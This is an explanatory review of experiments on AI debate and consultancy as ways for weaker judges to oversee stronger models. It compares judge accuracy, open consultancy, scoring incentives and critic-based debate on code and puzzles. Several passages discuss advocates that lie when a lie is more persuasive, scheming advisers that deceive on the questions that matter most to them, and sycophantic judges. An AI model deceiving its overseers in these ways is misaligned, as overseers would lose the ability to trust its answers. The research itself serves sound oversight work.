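Debate works equally well in all three rows. The first sample shows the largest gain and the lowest final accuracy because more of its judges started out wrong. A balanced sample is a sensible way to test whether debate moves people towards the truth whichever answer they start with. But it can't be used to predict how accurate a particular workforce would be, since a developer might hire mostly people who know the basics of a subject.

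The same applies to the COVID-19 study, where sceptics made up half the judges by design. Reweighting that sample would hardly change the debate result, because both groups began and ended at similar levels, but it would change the consultancy result a great deal, because the groups moved in opposite directions.

### The biases of model judges in 2024

Model judges don't get tired, but Khan and colleagues described four other weaknesses in the ones they tested, which were mainly GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. These models are old, so the findings are best used as a list of things to check in a new judge.

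Some judges showed position bias, favouring answer A or answer B regardless of which was correct. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as small as the human judges'. This was corrected by averaging each judge's results over both orders of the answers. Suppose that, out of 100 debates, a judge picks the right answer in both orders 70 times, the wrong answer in both orders 10 times, and answer A in both orders 20 times. The last 20 debates each count as half right, so the judge scores 80%. If the right answer had always been A, the same judge would have scored 90%.

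Averaging the results from both orders makes the score fair but doesn't make the judge any better. In practice, a verdict that changes with the order could be a reason to ask a person. Checking only for low confidence would have missed some of these reversals, because in about a quarter of them GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in both verdicts.

**Length.** In a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer the longer arguments. This could reflect a bias toward length or better evidence in the longer arguments, and the researchers found the two hard to separate. They therefore rejected drafts under 70 words or over the 150-word limit. Nine of the 16 judges surveyed said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, so people may prefer length too.

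GPT-4-Turbo read the same transcripts as the human judges and was consistently overconfident, whereas people judging debates were underconfident. Discarding its less confident verdicts therefore helped less, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were often wrong.

Model judges tended to be sycophantic, believing what an advocate told them even when the software had marked the advocate's quotes as unverified. A test on 150 questions changed these labels in finished transcripts. With the first prompt, accuracy was the same whether the correct side's quotes or the incorrect side's were marked unverified, so the judge was ignoring the labels. With stricter instructions, accuracy rose when the incorrect side's quotes were marked unverified and fell when the correct side's were, as it should if the judge discounts unverified quotes.

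Showing GPT-4-Turbo four judged debates before a new one raised its accuracy as a judge by about six points, but examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved after training to name the right answer on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected, but got worse after training to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

### What newer model judges do

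The more recent *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses model judges including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still shows them each debate in both orders.

Claude Sonnet 4 seems less overconfident than GPT-4-Turbo was in 2024. Its average confidence before a debate was about 85%, in line with its accuracy, and barely changed when accuracy fell to 79%. The comparison is rough because Claude Sonnet 4 rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, whereas Khan and colleagues calculated GPT-4-Turbo's from the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

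Debate did little to improve most of these judges' accuracy. Only GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly when it judged without an assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers suggest that the stronger models had probably seen the facts in training, so the debaters had little to add, while people had much more to learn.

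The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or false general belief, to mimic the human groups. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to go along with a consultant whichever belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. Debate, which adds an opponent, prevented this but strengthened the assigned belief. Accuracy rose slightly with a true belief, from 91% to 93%, and fell with a false one, from 13% to 8%.

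### Does it help to ask several judges?

Khan and colleagues had four to eight human verdicts on each question in each format, so they could test how accurate the judges would have been if they had voted. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer, so a judge who was 95% sure counted for more than one who was 55% sure. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to 95–98%. Six judges who were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach about 99% by simple majority, so these judges must have shared few of their errors.

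One reason is that each judge read a different transcript, so a vote could correct for a debater's poor choice of quotes as well as a judge's careless reading. Khan and colleagues leave open which mattered more. If the errors came mainly from the debaters, showing one transcript to six people would help much less.

Voting also improved consultancy. Some judges of a question probably heard an honest consultant while others heard a dishonest one, so together they saw evidence for both answers, as a single debate judge does.

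GPT-4-Turbo gained less from voting with itself. Its score rose about four points in debate, where three votes gave the full benefit, and fell slightly in consultancy.

The experiments on science claims come closer to testing people who share a transcript. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Individual accuracy ranged from 54% to 63% across the three conditions the members came from, so voting seems to have added a few points at most.

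Letting people discuss the debate before their final verdict did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among model judges, discussion was sometimes harmful. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. Forcing the panel to agree cut its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

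Seven copies of the same model did no better than three. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, but those judges were also given different demographic profiles, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of profiles helped.

### Can a model judge stand in for a human one?

A researcher who uses a model judge to predict how people would judge needs one that makes the same mistakes as people, while a developer who uses it to supervise another model needs one that makes few mistakes.

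The 2024 models had mixed success in predicting how people would judge. Both ranked debate above consultancy, but the gap was 22 points for the models and 10 for people. The models also seemed to respond to different arguments than people did. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 a much stronger debater than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but when Khan and colleagues showed people debates by each model, the results were very similar.

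Telling a model to play a person doesn't necessarily solve this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for model judges that didn't imitate anyone. The imitating judges may be useful supervisors for COVID-19 claims, but they are a poor guide to how people would do because they scored about eight points higher than people did.

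The imitation breaks down further when the judge is supposed to begin with a false belief. The next table uses the science claims:

| Judge with a false general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |

The models may have been following instructions more than weighing evidence. They were prompted to respond from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model could reasonably prioritize the first instruction, which a person with a mistaken belief doesn't have.

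Model judges are still useful for research because they are much cheaper than human judges. The science-claims study collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people. Khan and colleagues used model judges to tune their prompts and debaters, then tried the promising versions on people. This approach is sensible as long as researchers test on people before drawing conclusions about them.

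Before using a model judge for supervision, a developer would have to test that model in the format it will use, because debate helps some models and not others. The test should also include questions the judge can't already answer from its training, because a model that scores well on settled facts may have recognized the answer without following the debate.

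## Is consultancy a fair comparison for debate?

In Khan and colleagues' main test, debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by 10 with human judges. But the experimenters made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. A real adviser that knew more than the judge would usually pick the right answer, so its choice would itself be evidence, which random assignment removes. Kenton and colleagues, who assigned answers the same way and also found debate ahead, think this method probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

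The trusting judge in the invented consultancy example is right 95% of the time when the advocate is right and 45% of the time when the advocate is wrong. That judge scores 70% when the experimenters assign the advocate's answers at random, but 90% when the advocate chooses freely and picks correctly 90% of the time, even though the judge is no better at spotting a wrong answer. If the same judge scored 80% in debate, that would be ten points higher than in consultancy with assigned answers, but ten points lower than in consultancy with freely chosen ones.

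The next table covers 1,000 questions, of which the free advocate gets 900 right. The debate judge is assumed to be right 80% of the time, whichever answer the advocate prefers.

| Judge | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the advocate | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% |
| Trusting judge, one advocate | 45 of 900 | 55 of 100 | 90% |
| Same judge, in a debate | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 80% |

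The trusting judge catches 45 mistakes but also overrules 45 right answers, so their accuracy is the same as if they had accepted every answer. Debate has the lowest accuracy but lets through the fewest mistakes.

Something similar would probably happen with the hidden stories. A model that had read the story picked the right answer 92.5% of the time. A judge who always agreed with an equally accurate free consultant would therefore beat both model judges (76%) and human judges (88%) in debate.

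### What each comparison holds constant

Researchers have tried three other arrangements. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) chooses an answer, and an opponent defends the other. In double consultancy, one judge sees a separate consultancy for each of the two answers, and the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
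|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy and debate | The judge starts with even odds | Debate adds the case for the other answer and the chance to rebut |
| Assigned and open consultancy | The judge hears one advocate | The advocate picks the answer, so it is right more often |
| Open consultancy and open debate | The advocate picks the answer | Open debate adds an opponent |
| Double consultancy and debate | The judge hears a case for each answer | Debate adds rebuttal |

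Double consultancy addresses the complaint that a consultancy judge may hear only the wrong side. If debate still does better, it is probably because the advocates reply to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael introduced double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and according to *Confirmation bias*, it was the strongest baseline they tried.

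That result isn't surprising, because rebuttals seemed to help model judges little in Khan and colleagues' tests. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between three rounds of debate and a single simultaneous round, which is almost a double consultancy. For model judges, much of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy may therefore come from hearing both cases. Human judges may benefit more from rebuttals, but neither study tested human judges with double consultancy.

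### The argument for letting the advocate choose

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argues that open consultancy is usually better than ordinary consultancy, and sometimes better than debate, for getting answers from an untrusted AI. His version relies on training the advocate, which picks an answer and argues for it. The judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the developer uses the estimate as the advocate's reward. After training, the developer accepts whatever the advocate picks, without using the judge.

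This sounds reckless if the advocate may be trying to deceive people. Roger replies that training for persuasiveness pushes the advocate towards whichever answer is easier to defend, even if it would rather lie. Let *c*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the best argument for it, and *c*ₗ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the best argument for that. An advocate that knows both numbers expects a higher reward from telling the truth whenever *c*ₜ is greater than *c*ₗ.

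Suppose *c*ₜ is 65% and *c*ₗ is 60%. An ordinary consultancy judge would accept either argument and be right half the time. In open consultancy, the advocate would always choose the true answer because 65% is higher than 60%, and the judge would always be right. But if the numbers were reversed, the advocate would always choose the false answer and the judge would always be wrong, while random assignment would still leave the judge right half the time. Roger accepts this, but says that a developer who knew the question was of this kind should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

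He also thinks open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose the judge's estimates average 60% for true arguments and 55% for false ones, but the estimate for any single argument varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. A debate judge who picked the more convincing of two arguments would be right only about 57% of the time. In open consultancy, a trained advocate that can't predict these swings does best by choosing the side with the higher average, so it always argues for the truth. The example assumes that the swings are independent and that hearing the arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing they are. Roger calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

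He also argues that when a question needs a long calculation, an assigned debater can't safely show the calculation as it goes, because the result may support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then commit to an answer.

Roger gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the *QuALITY* stories. He put the chance at 50% on *GPQA*, a set of very hard science questions, if the advocate could reason before choosing.

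### Akbir Khan's reply

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 debate study, objected that an argument isn't equally convincing in every format. He could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a consultancy judge might accept whichever one it heard. A debate judge sees both and has to choose, so the probabilities it assigns to the two answers add up to 100%. Khan thinks much of debate's value lies in this comparison and in the experts' replies to each other, which Roger's example leaves out.

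Khan also sees no reason to assume that the truth is more convincing in consultancy when the judge is not an expert. A scheming advocate that can choose its answer will lie whenever the lie is more convincing. He considers open consultancy a better baseline for AI control, where the main worry is that a model is scheming, than for scalable oversight, where the main worry is that it knows more than the judge.

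Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, and that he may have overstated the advantage of open consultancy over ordinary consultancy. But he thought only experiments could show when, and on which tasks, the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

The results from the hidden stories partly support both of them. In consultancy, human judges found true arguments much more convincing than false ones, but model judges found them only slightly more convincing. Roger's argument also has to hold for each question, and a small average advantage could hide many questions where the lie was easier to defend.

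### Why experimenters assign the answer

Another researcher involved in the consultancy experiments defended the even odds in a comment on Roger's post. The experiments measure how much useful information a judge gets from a format, so the researcher argued that judges should start with the same amount of information in both formats. If judges already know that a model is right 90% of the time, they can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room to measure whether the format helps. The researcher would not use 50–50 consultancy to answer real questions, and thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate.

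Assigned consultancy also represents an adviser whose honesty the judge can't assume. When an adviser is mostly honest, a judge can have high average accuracy but fail to catch the lies. Suppose an adviser tells the truth on 980 questions and lies on the 20 that matter most to it. The trusting judge would be right 94% of the time and still accept 11 of the 20 lies.

Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But he argued that someone deciding how to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative that can withstand scheming. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy mainly helps researchers judge whether debate is working, rather than whether to choose it over other ways of using an untrusted expert.

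### What happens when the advocate picks the wrong answer?

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate using conversations they had already run. Each question had two consultancies, one for each answer, and they kept the one in which the consultant defended the answer it gave when asked directly. In each debate, they called the debater defending that answer the protagonist. Labelling the debaters did not change the debates, so overall accuracy in open debate should be essentially the same as in ordinary debate.

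The advocate, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the correct answer to 88% of questions about a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions that included images. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

Judges did slightly better with open consultancy when the advocate was right, but much better with open debate when it was wrong. Overall, they were more accurate with open consultancy on the hidden-article questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

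Kenton and colleagues report that consultancy judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. Such a judge can't improve on the consultant. If it agreed 90% of the time regardless, its accuracy on the hidden-article questions would be:

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12% ≈ 80%

The judge would do better to accept every answer the consultant gives, which would score 88%. Training the consultant on the judge's verdicts would be worse still, because the consultant would be rewarded as much for its mistakes as for its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider catching the stronger model's mistakes perhaps the most important test. Open debate does better on it.

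In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post about the study, Roger replied that he sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its honest mistakes. He wanted to know whether an advocate trained to be convincing would still defend what it believes. We can't tell from this experiment, because nobody trained the advocate. His comments also prompted the researchers to look for bugs, and the corrected charts they published in July 2024 showed higher accuracy for open consultancy.

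Letting the advocate choose its answer also changes which questions it gets wrong. Judges were less accurate with a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer than with one assigned a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Assigned consultancy spreads wrong answers evenly over easy and hard questions, so it may make a judge look better at catching real mistakes than the judge is.

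### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare formats. It describes a hypothetical format, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well despite providing no oversight.

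They propose measuring how much more an advocate gains by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(*t*) − log(*f*)

Here *t* is the judge's probability for the true answer after an advocate defends it, and *f* is the judge's probability for the false answer after an advocate defends that. In consultancy, these come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 100%. If *t* is 80% and *f* is 60%, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means that an advocate does as well by lying as by telling the truth, and a negative score means that it does better by lying. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge gives 100% to whichever answer the advocate defends.

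The logarithm causes trouble when a probability is zero, so the researchers used another version in their experiment:

−[(*t* − 1)² + *f*²] + [*t*² + (*f* − 1)²]

This simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*), which ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were the advocates, some with a calculator.

| Format | Agent score difference |
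|---|---|
| Naive judging | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate gave advocates the strongest incentive to tell the truth, but only slightly stronger than naive judging. Consultancy gave a much weaker incentive, even though its judge could ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation gave consultants more opportunity to manipulate the judge. But the consultants' prompt also told them that their sole goal was to convince the judge, and the single-argument prompt was worded differently, so the conversation may not explain the whole gap.

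The new measure always ranks formats in the same order as the old one. Accuracy in assigned consultancy already depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often the judge accepts wrong ones. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, the average probability for the correct answer is ½ + ½(*t* − *f*), which rises and falls with the new measure, 2(*t* − *f*). The benchmark therefore justifies the effect of random assignment more than it removes it, because finding out how much a lie would earn requires making the advocate lie. The score still depends on how well current models lie on request, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do it better.

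### Can people beat an adviser that is usually right?

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people knew the AI was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, one on each subject, after talking freely with a model. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much as in a double consultancy.

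The participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, which matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges in open debate. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

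Their figures also show what random assignment would do to a real group of judges. Each person had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right, or 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was. If the model had been wrong half the time and they had judged equally well, their accuracy would have been:

½ × 82% + ½ × 38% = 60%

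The mix of right and wrong answers alone would account for an 11-point drop. Even the 38% may overstate how well the judges did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation.

The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and the answer was right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written for them to research when checking its answer.

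People who got the list scored 73% and the others 74%, so neither group did better than simply deferring to the AI. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, but with only ten people in the group, this may have more to do with those two than with working without AI.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three minor claims in an explanation may come to trust its conclusion, even if the fourth is wrong. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the problem.

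The researchers warn that the same bias could affect judges who never consult the model, if they can guess what it would say. For example, someone checking whether a model is safe probably knows that the model would say it is. Assigned debate hides the model's own preference from the judge, which makes the experiment cleaner but may be hard to arrange in practice.

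## Does debate still help when nothing is hidden from the judge?

When the judge can't read the story, an opponent can help without making a good argument, because it has an incentive to quote the passages that the other side would leave out. One quoted line can be enough to answer a question about the plot, so this doesn't require more quotation overall. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, two human debaters together revealed less of the story than a single consultant did, but they showed the judge evidence for both answers.

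If the judge can already see everything, debaters have no new evidence to offer. Suppose a logic puzzle gives a list of facts, including "Fae is a cat", and asks whether Fae is a herbivore. Two debaters can only point to facts the judge has already read and argue about what follows from them. If one makes a faulty inference, the other can object, but the judge still has to see why the inference is faulty. Debate can therefore help only by improving the judge's attention to the facts or reasoning about them.

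This is closer to the problem that debate is meant to solve. Kenton and colleagues expect future systems to surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, as well as in access to information. They also doubt that overseers will usually have anything like the quote-verifying software that seems to account for much of debate's success with the hidden stories.

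### The early results

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns and found no significant benefit for human judges. The judges could read the story briefly, so it was only partly hidden from them. The debates were also much shorter than later ones, which makes it hard to tell how much the judges' access to the text mattered.

Khan and colleagues also tried debate on a few datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, using the same model as both debater and judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did no better than standard ways of asking one model for an answer, and sometimes did worse. But this is a poor test of oversight, because the judge was as capable as the debaters, so there was no gap in ability for them to help close.

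### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for all the debaters and mostly weaker models as judges. Three of their nine tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the story experiments. Another five hid nothing and used text questions on school mathematics with answers written as short programs, formal logic, common misconceptions, very hard science, and a mix of school and college subjects. The last task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

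One set of science questions appears in two versions. In the visible version, everyone sees only the question and the two answers. In the hidden version, the debaters also get an expert's explanation of the correct answer and can quote from it.

With assigned answers, debate beat consultancy on the hidden articles and on the visible text questions. For the image questions, the paper's main text calls consultancy significantly worse than debate, while an appendix indicates that the difference was not significant. Since random assignment probably makes consultancy weak, comparing debate with the judge's unaided answer is more demanding:

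| Judge | Hidden article | Visible text questions | Visible image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

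Debate clearly helped every judge except the weakest when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see all the text, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and the evidence for that is weak because it rests on one p-value of 0.037 among four judges. The researchers think the two middle judges are the most informative, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 has nothing to learn from debaters who are only as capable as it is. They conclude that debate has at best a small advantage over asking a mid-strength judge directly. These results pool all five text tasks, so they don't show whether debate helped more with mathematics than with logic.

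On the hidden-article tasks, every judge, including the weakest model, did best when it was given the article itself instead of a debate about it.

### The judge becomes the weak point

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer to a text question with nothing hidden from it. In 11 of the 12 debates from the logic task, the judge made a logical error, and in the other, the debater with the right answer argued poorly. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't make use of this.

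The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and they went wrong for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side found a reading that supported its answer. Two went wrong because of poor debating and two because the judge was inattentive. One involved a logical error, and one couldn't be settled without outside information.

When human judges got hidden-story debates wrong, the most common cause was the correct debater failing to quote useful evidence. Better debaters could fix that, but they would help less when a judge sees a correct objection and can't tell that it is correct.

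### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, reports more encouraging results on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. A model called the proposer wrote its own solution to a problem instead of being assigned an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, then decided whether to agree with the solution and explained why. The two exchanged arguments over two rounds without changing their positions, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

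The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so random assignment did not put consultancy at a disadvantage. Where possible, they also reused the same solutions across formats, so that differences in scores would reflect what the judge read about a solution rather than differences between the solutions themselves.

The experiments used 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 abstract puzzles of *ARC-AGI-2*. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and a hidden answer grid did the same for each puzzle. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole proposed solution. The five pairings of stronger model and judge gave the following results. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are model sizes in billions of parameters.

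| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 12.1% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 16.9% | 1.4 points |
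| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, and the researchers estimate that their experiment would probably have detected a true gain of more than three to five points.

### What a gain of 14 points means

Because macro-F1 averages the judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions, a gain of 14 points doesn't mean 14 points more accuracy. The score for each group is called F1:

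F1 = 2 × right verdicts in the group ÷ (2 × right verdicts in the group + all wrong verdicts)

Qwen3.5-122B solved about 74% of the programming problems, so out of 1,000 solutions roughly 737 would be correct and 263 incorrect. Applying the judge's error rates gives approximately these numbers:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 702 of 737 | 703 of 737 |
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 103 of 263 | 176 of 263 |
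| All wrong verdicts | 195 | 121 |
| F1 on correct solutions | 88% | 92% |
| F1 on incorrect solutions | 51% | 74% |
| Macro-F1 | 70% | 83% |

Accuracy rises by only about seven points, from 80.5% with consultancy to 87.9% with debate. Macro-F1 rises about twice as much because incorrect solutions are the smaller group but count for half the score. In this example, nearly all the improvement comes from the judge accepting 87 incorrect solutions instead of 160. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, debate would prevent the model from being rewarded for almost half of the incorrect solutions accepted under consultancy.

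On the puzzles, the proposer's explanation helped the judge recognize correct rules but also made incorrect ones look convincing. When the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the solution, it rejected a correct solution in 21% of its verdicts and accepted an incorrect one in 16%. In consultancy, where it also saw the explanation, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrongful acceptances rose to 27.7%. Debate kept most of the reduction in wrongful rejections and lowered wrongful acceptances to 18.5%.

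### Is the critic better than the judge, and does the judge check?

The models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate didn't help. This advantage might make a critic useful even when it is a copy of the proposer, but Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's advantage over the judge was a better guide to whether debate would help. They also looked at whether the judge checked claims for itself, by working through the code or puzzle, or only summarized the participants' arguments.

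| Stronger model and judge | Critic's wrong verdicts | Judge's wrong verdicts, seeing only the solution | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 10.7% | 21.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 9.1% | 24.2% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 21.9% | 37.0% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 20.3% | 16.7% | 82% | 31% |
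| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 23.7% | 25.1% | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the unaided judge. The gpt-oss critic made more mistakes than its judge, so the judge would have done worse by copying the critic's verdicts. In the remaining pairing, the two were about equally reliable. The judges in these last two pairings also checked less when a critic was present, as if a second opinion made checking unnecessary.

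The figures for checking cover only correct verdicts. Claude Opus read the transcripts and classified the judges' behaviour, and no person has yet checked a sample of its work. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss as noise, but smaller differences may not mean much.

One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When the judge saw only the solution, it retraced the problem's examples and one trivial case, found no errors, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge worked it out again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The program failed to reject this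 case, so the judge rejected the program.

In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic also found a real bug. The program gave the wrong output when *n* = 0, although the critic misstated what that output was. The judge drew up a table of test cases using a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain. It dismissed the critic's objection and approved the program with 99% confidence, although tracing a few lines of code would have revealed the bug.

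Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or reduced it. They suspect that a weak judge follows its own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. So a judge needs to be good at checking as well as willing to check. In the gpt-oss example, the judge's table looked like careful checking.

### Did the rebuttals matter?

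Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening message. In the three successful pairings, this worked as well as the full debate, and the judge gave the same verdict either way on 94% to 99% of the problems. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but the judge's macro-F1 did not improve.

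Leaving out the rebuttals saves money. With the Claude models, the estimated cost per puzzle was $0.76 for a judgement with only the critic's opening, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. With the Gemini models, the estimates were $0.13 and $0.49.

The benefit also seems to come from criticism rather than extra computation. On the programming problems, the researchers tried two consultants that each wrote and defended their own solution without seeing the other's. This didn't significantly help the Qwen3.5-35B judge, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

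Rebuttals could still be useful in training. The models hadn't been trained to debate, and training might teach them to use later rounds better. Without rebuttals, a critic might also learn to make objections that sound good but are wrong.

### How much depends on the judge and its instructions?

The gain of 14 points for Qwen3.5-122B is probably too high. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own checks. The researchers noticed that this judge sometimes invented a bug in a correct program that the proposer and critic had both approved. They tried shorter instructions without these warnings, and also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself:

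| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 in consultancy | Macro-F1 in debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Shorter | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Shorter | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 points, not significant |

Debate's gain over consultancy shrinks because better instructions or a better judge raise the consultancy scores, while the debate scores hardly change. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain for the smaller judge. In the last two rows, the same model plays the proposer, critic and judge, and debate adds little, much as in the early tests by Khan and colleagues.

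The shorter instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form, and debate still didn't help it. The researchers did not repeat this test on the puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also depend on how the instructions are worded. With only 120 puzzles, those gains are imprecise, and the true gain for the Claude pairing could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points.

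### What five pairings can and can't establish

Elasky and colleagues caution that their explanation fits five pairings but is not an established rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both absent in all five, so the experiment can't show whether debate would work with only one. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so general ability could explain both conditions. No pairing tested the same models on both code and puzzles.

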